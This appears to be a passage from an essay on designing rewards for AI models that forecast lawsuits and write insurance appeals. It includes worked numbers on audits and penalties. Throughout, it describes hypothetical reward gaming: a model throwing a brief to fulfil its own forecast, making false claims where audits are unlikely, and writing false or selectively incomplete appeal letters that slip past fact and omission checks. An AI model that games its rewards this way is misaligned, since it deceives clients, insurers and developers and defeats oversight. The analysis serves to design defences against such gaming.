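Suppose a claimant's true chance of winning is 70%. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.75, and a forecast of certain victory scores only 0.70, so the model does best by reporting the true chance. Training that rewards a model only for naming the recorded outcome, as in Yang and colleagues' system and the issue-tree study, doesn't teach it how confident to be.

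Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts removes the incentive to persuade only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. A model that both forecasts a case and writes the brief could predict a loss and then write a weak brief to make the forecast come true. A client who hears that the chance of winning is 10% may drop the case, leaving no outcome to score. The forecasts that earn rewards should therefore stay hidden from everyone involved in the case.

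An AI that forecasts verdicts accurately will also predict the court's mistakes, so its forecasts can help a client decide whether to sue but don't show who is right. To train it to show who is right, the developer would have to reward forecasts of facts that become known later.

### Checking a sample of wins later

Later facts can also correct a reward for winning. A developer could pick wins at random, investigate each one thoroughly and penalise the model for those it didn't deserve. If a win earns 1, the developer audits a share a of the wins, and each false win that an audit finds costs K, then a false win is worth on average

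1 − a × K

If a win earns a reward of 1 and 5% of wins are audited, a penalty of 20 for each false win detected reduces the average reward for a false win to zero. If the audits detect only 80% of the false wins they check, the penalty must be 25. If they also wrongly judged 5% of the deserved wins they checked to be false, the average reward for a deserved win would fall from 1 to about 0.94. Such rare, large penalties would make training noisy, so the developer might do better to use the audits to find and correct the judge's errors.

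The cases to audit have to be chosen at random. Exonerations are also a kind of audit, but they aren't a random sample. Of the 147 in 2024, 85 were for homicide, and specialist organisations or prosecutors' review units had worked on 63%. A model that learned which cases get such attention could make its false claims in the others.

The other obstacle is that the truth can take years to come out. People exonerated in 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison. Kerry Max Cook, whom a Texas jury convicted of murder in 1978, accepted a plea deal in 1999. Two months later, DNA results pointed to another man, but the state's highest criminal court did not declare Cook innocent until 2024. No developer could wait that long to reward a model, so audits are more practical where the truth comes out within weeks, such as when approved software crashes.

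### An insurance appeal

Suppose a developer trains a model to write appeals for patients whose health insurer has refused to pay for back surgery. The policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy first, and one patient's file shows that he stopped after three. The model could write:

- a *complete* letter, which admits this and argues for an exception
- a *selective* letter, which describes the physiotherapy but not how long it lasted
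- a *false* letter, which says he completed six weeks

Suppose the insurer approves 40% of complete letters, 55% of selective ones and 70% of false ones, and the model earns a reward of 1 for each approval. The developer then adds a fact check against the patient's file, which catches 80% of false letters and subtracts 1 from the reward for each one. Finally, the developer adds an omission check, which subtracts 0.5 for each letter it flags. It flags 60% of the letters that hide the three weeks, including the false ones, and wrongly flags 5% of complete letters.

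| Letter | Approvals alone | With fact check | With fact and omission checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Selective | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| False | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

If the reward depends only on approvals, the model learns to lie. Adding a fact check removes the incentive to lie, but the model then gets the most reward by leaving out the awkward fact. The complete letter gets the highest reward only when there is also a check for omissions.

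This depends on how well the omission check works. The selective letter gains 0.15 in approvals, so with a penalty of 0.5 the check must flag selective letters at least 30 percentage points more often than complete ones. Here the difference is 55 points. If the model learned to write "attended physiotherapy in March" and the check accepted that as disclosure, detection might fall to 30%, and the selective letter would earn the higher reward again. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment often made this kind of mistake: they treated an unstated point as stated.

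Some files give the model a better option than the simple lie. If a doctor's note shows leg weakness that qualifies the patient for an exception, a truthful letter quoting the note might succeed 85% of the time. Even a reward for approvals alone would then favour the truthful letter, provided the model found the note.

The checks make the letter honest, but they don't establish whether the patient is entitled to surgery. The insurer saves money by refusing, so it may reject deserving patients, and it could reject more of them if only the patient's side has to disclose unfavorable facts. The developer could have independent doctors review a random sample of appeals with the full medical file and base part of the reward on their findings. The sample should include refusals as well as approvals, because otherwise the model would get no reward for a good letter that the insurer wrongly rejected.
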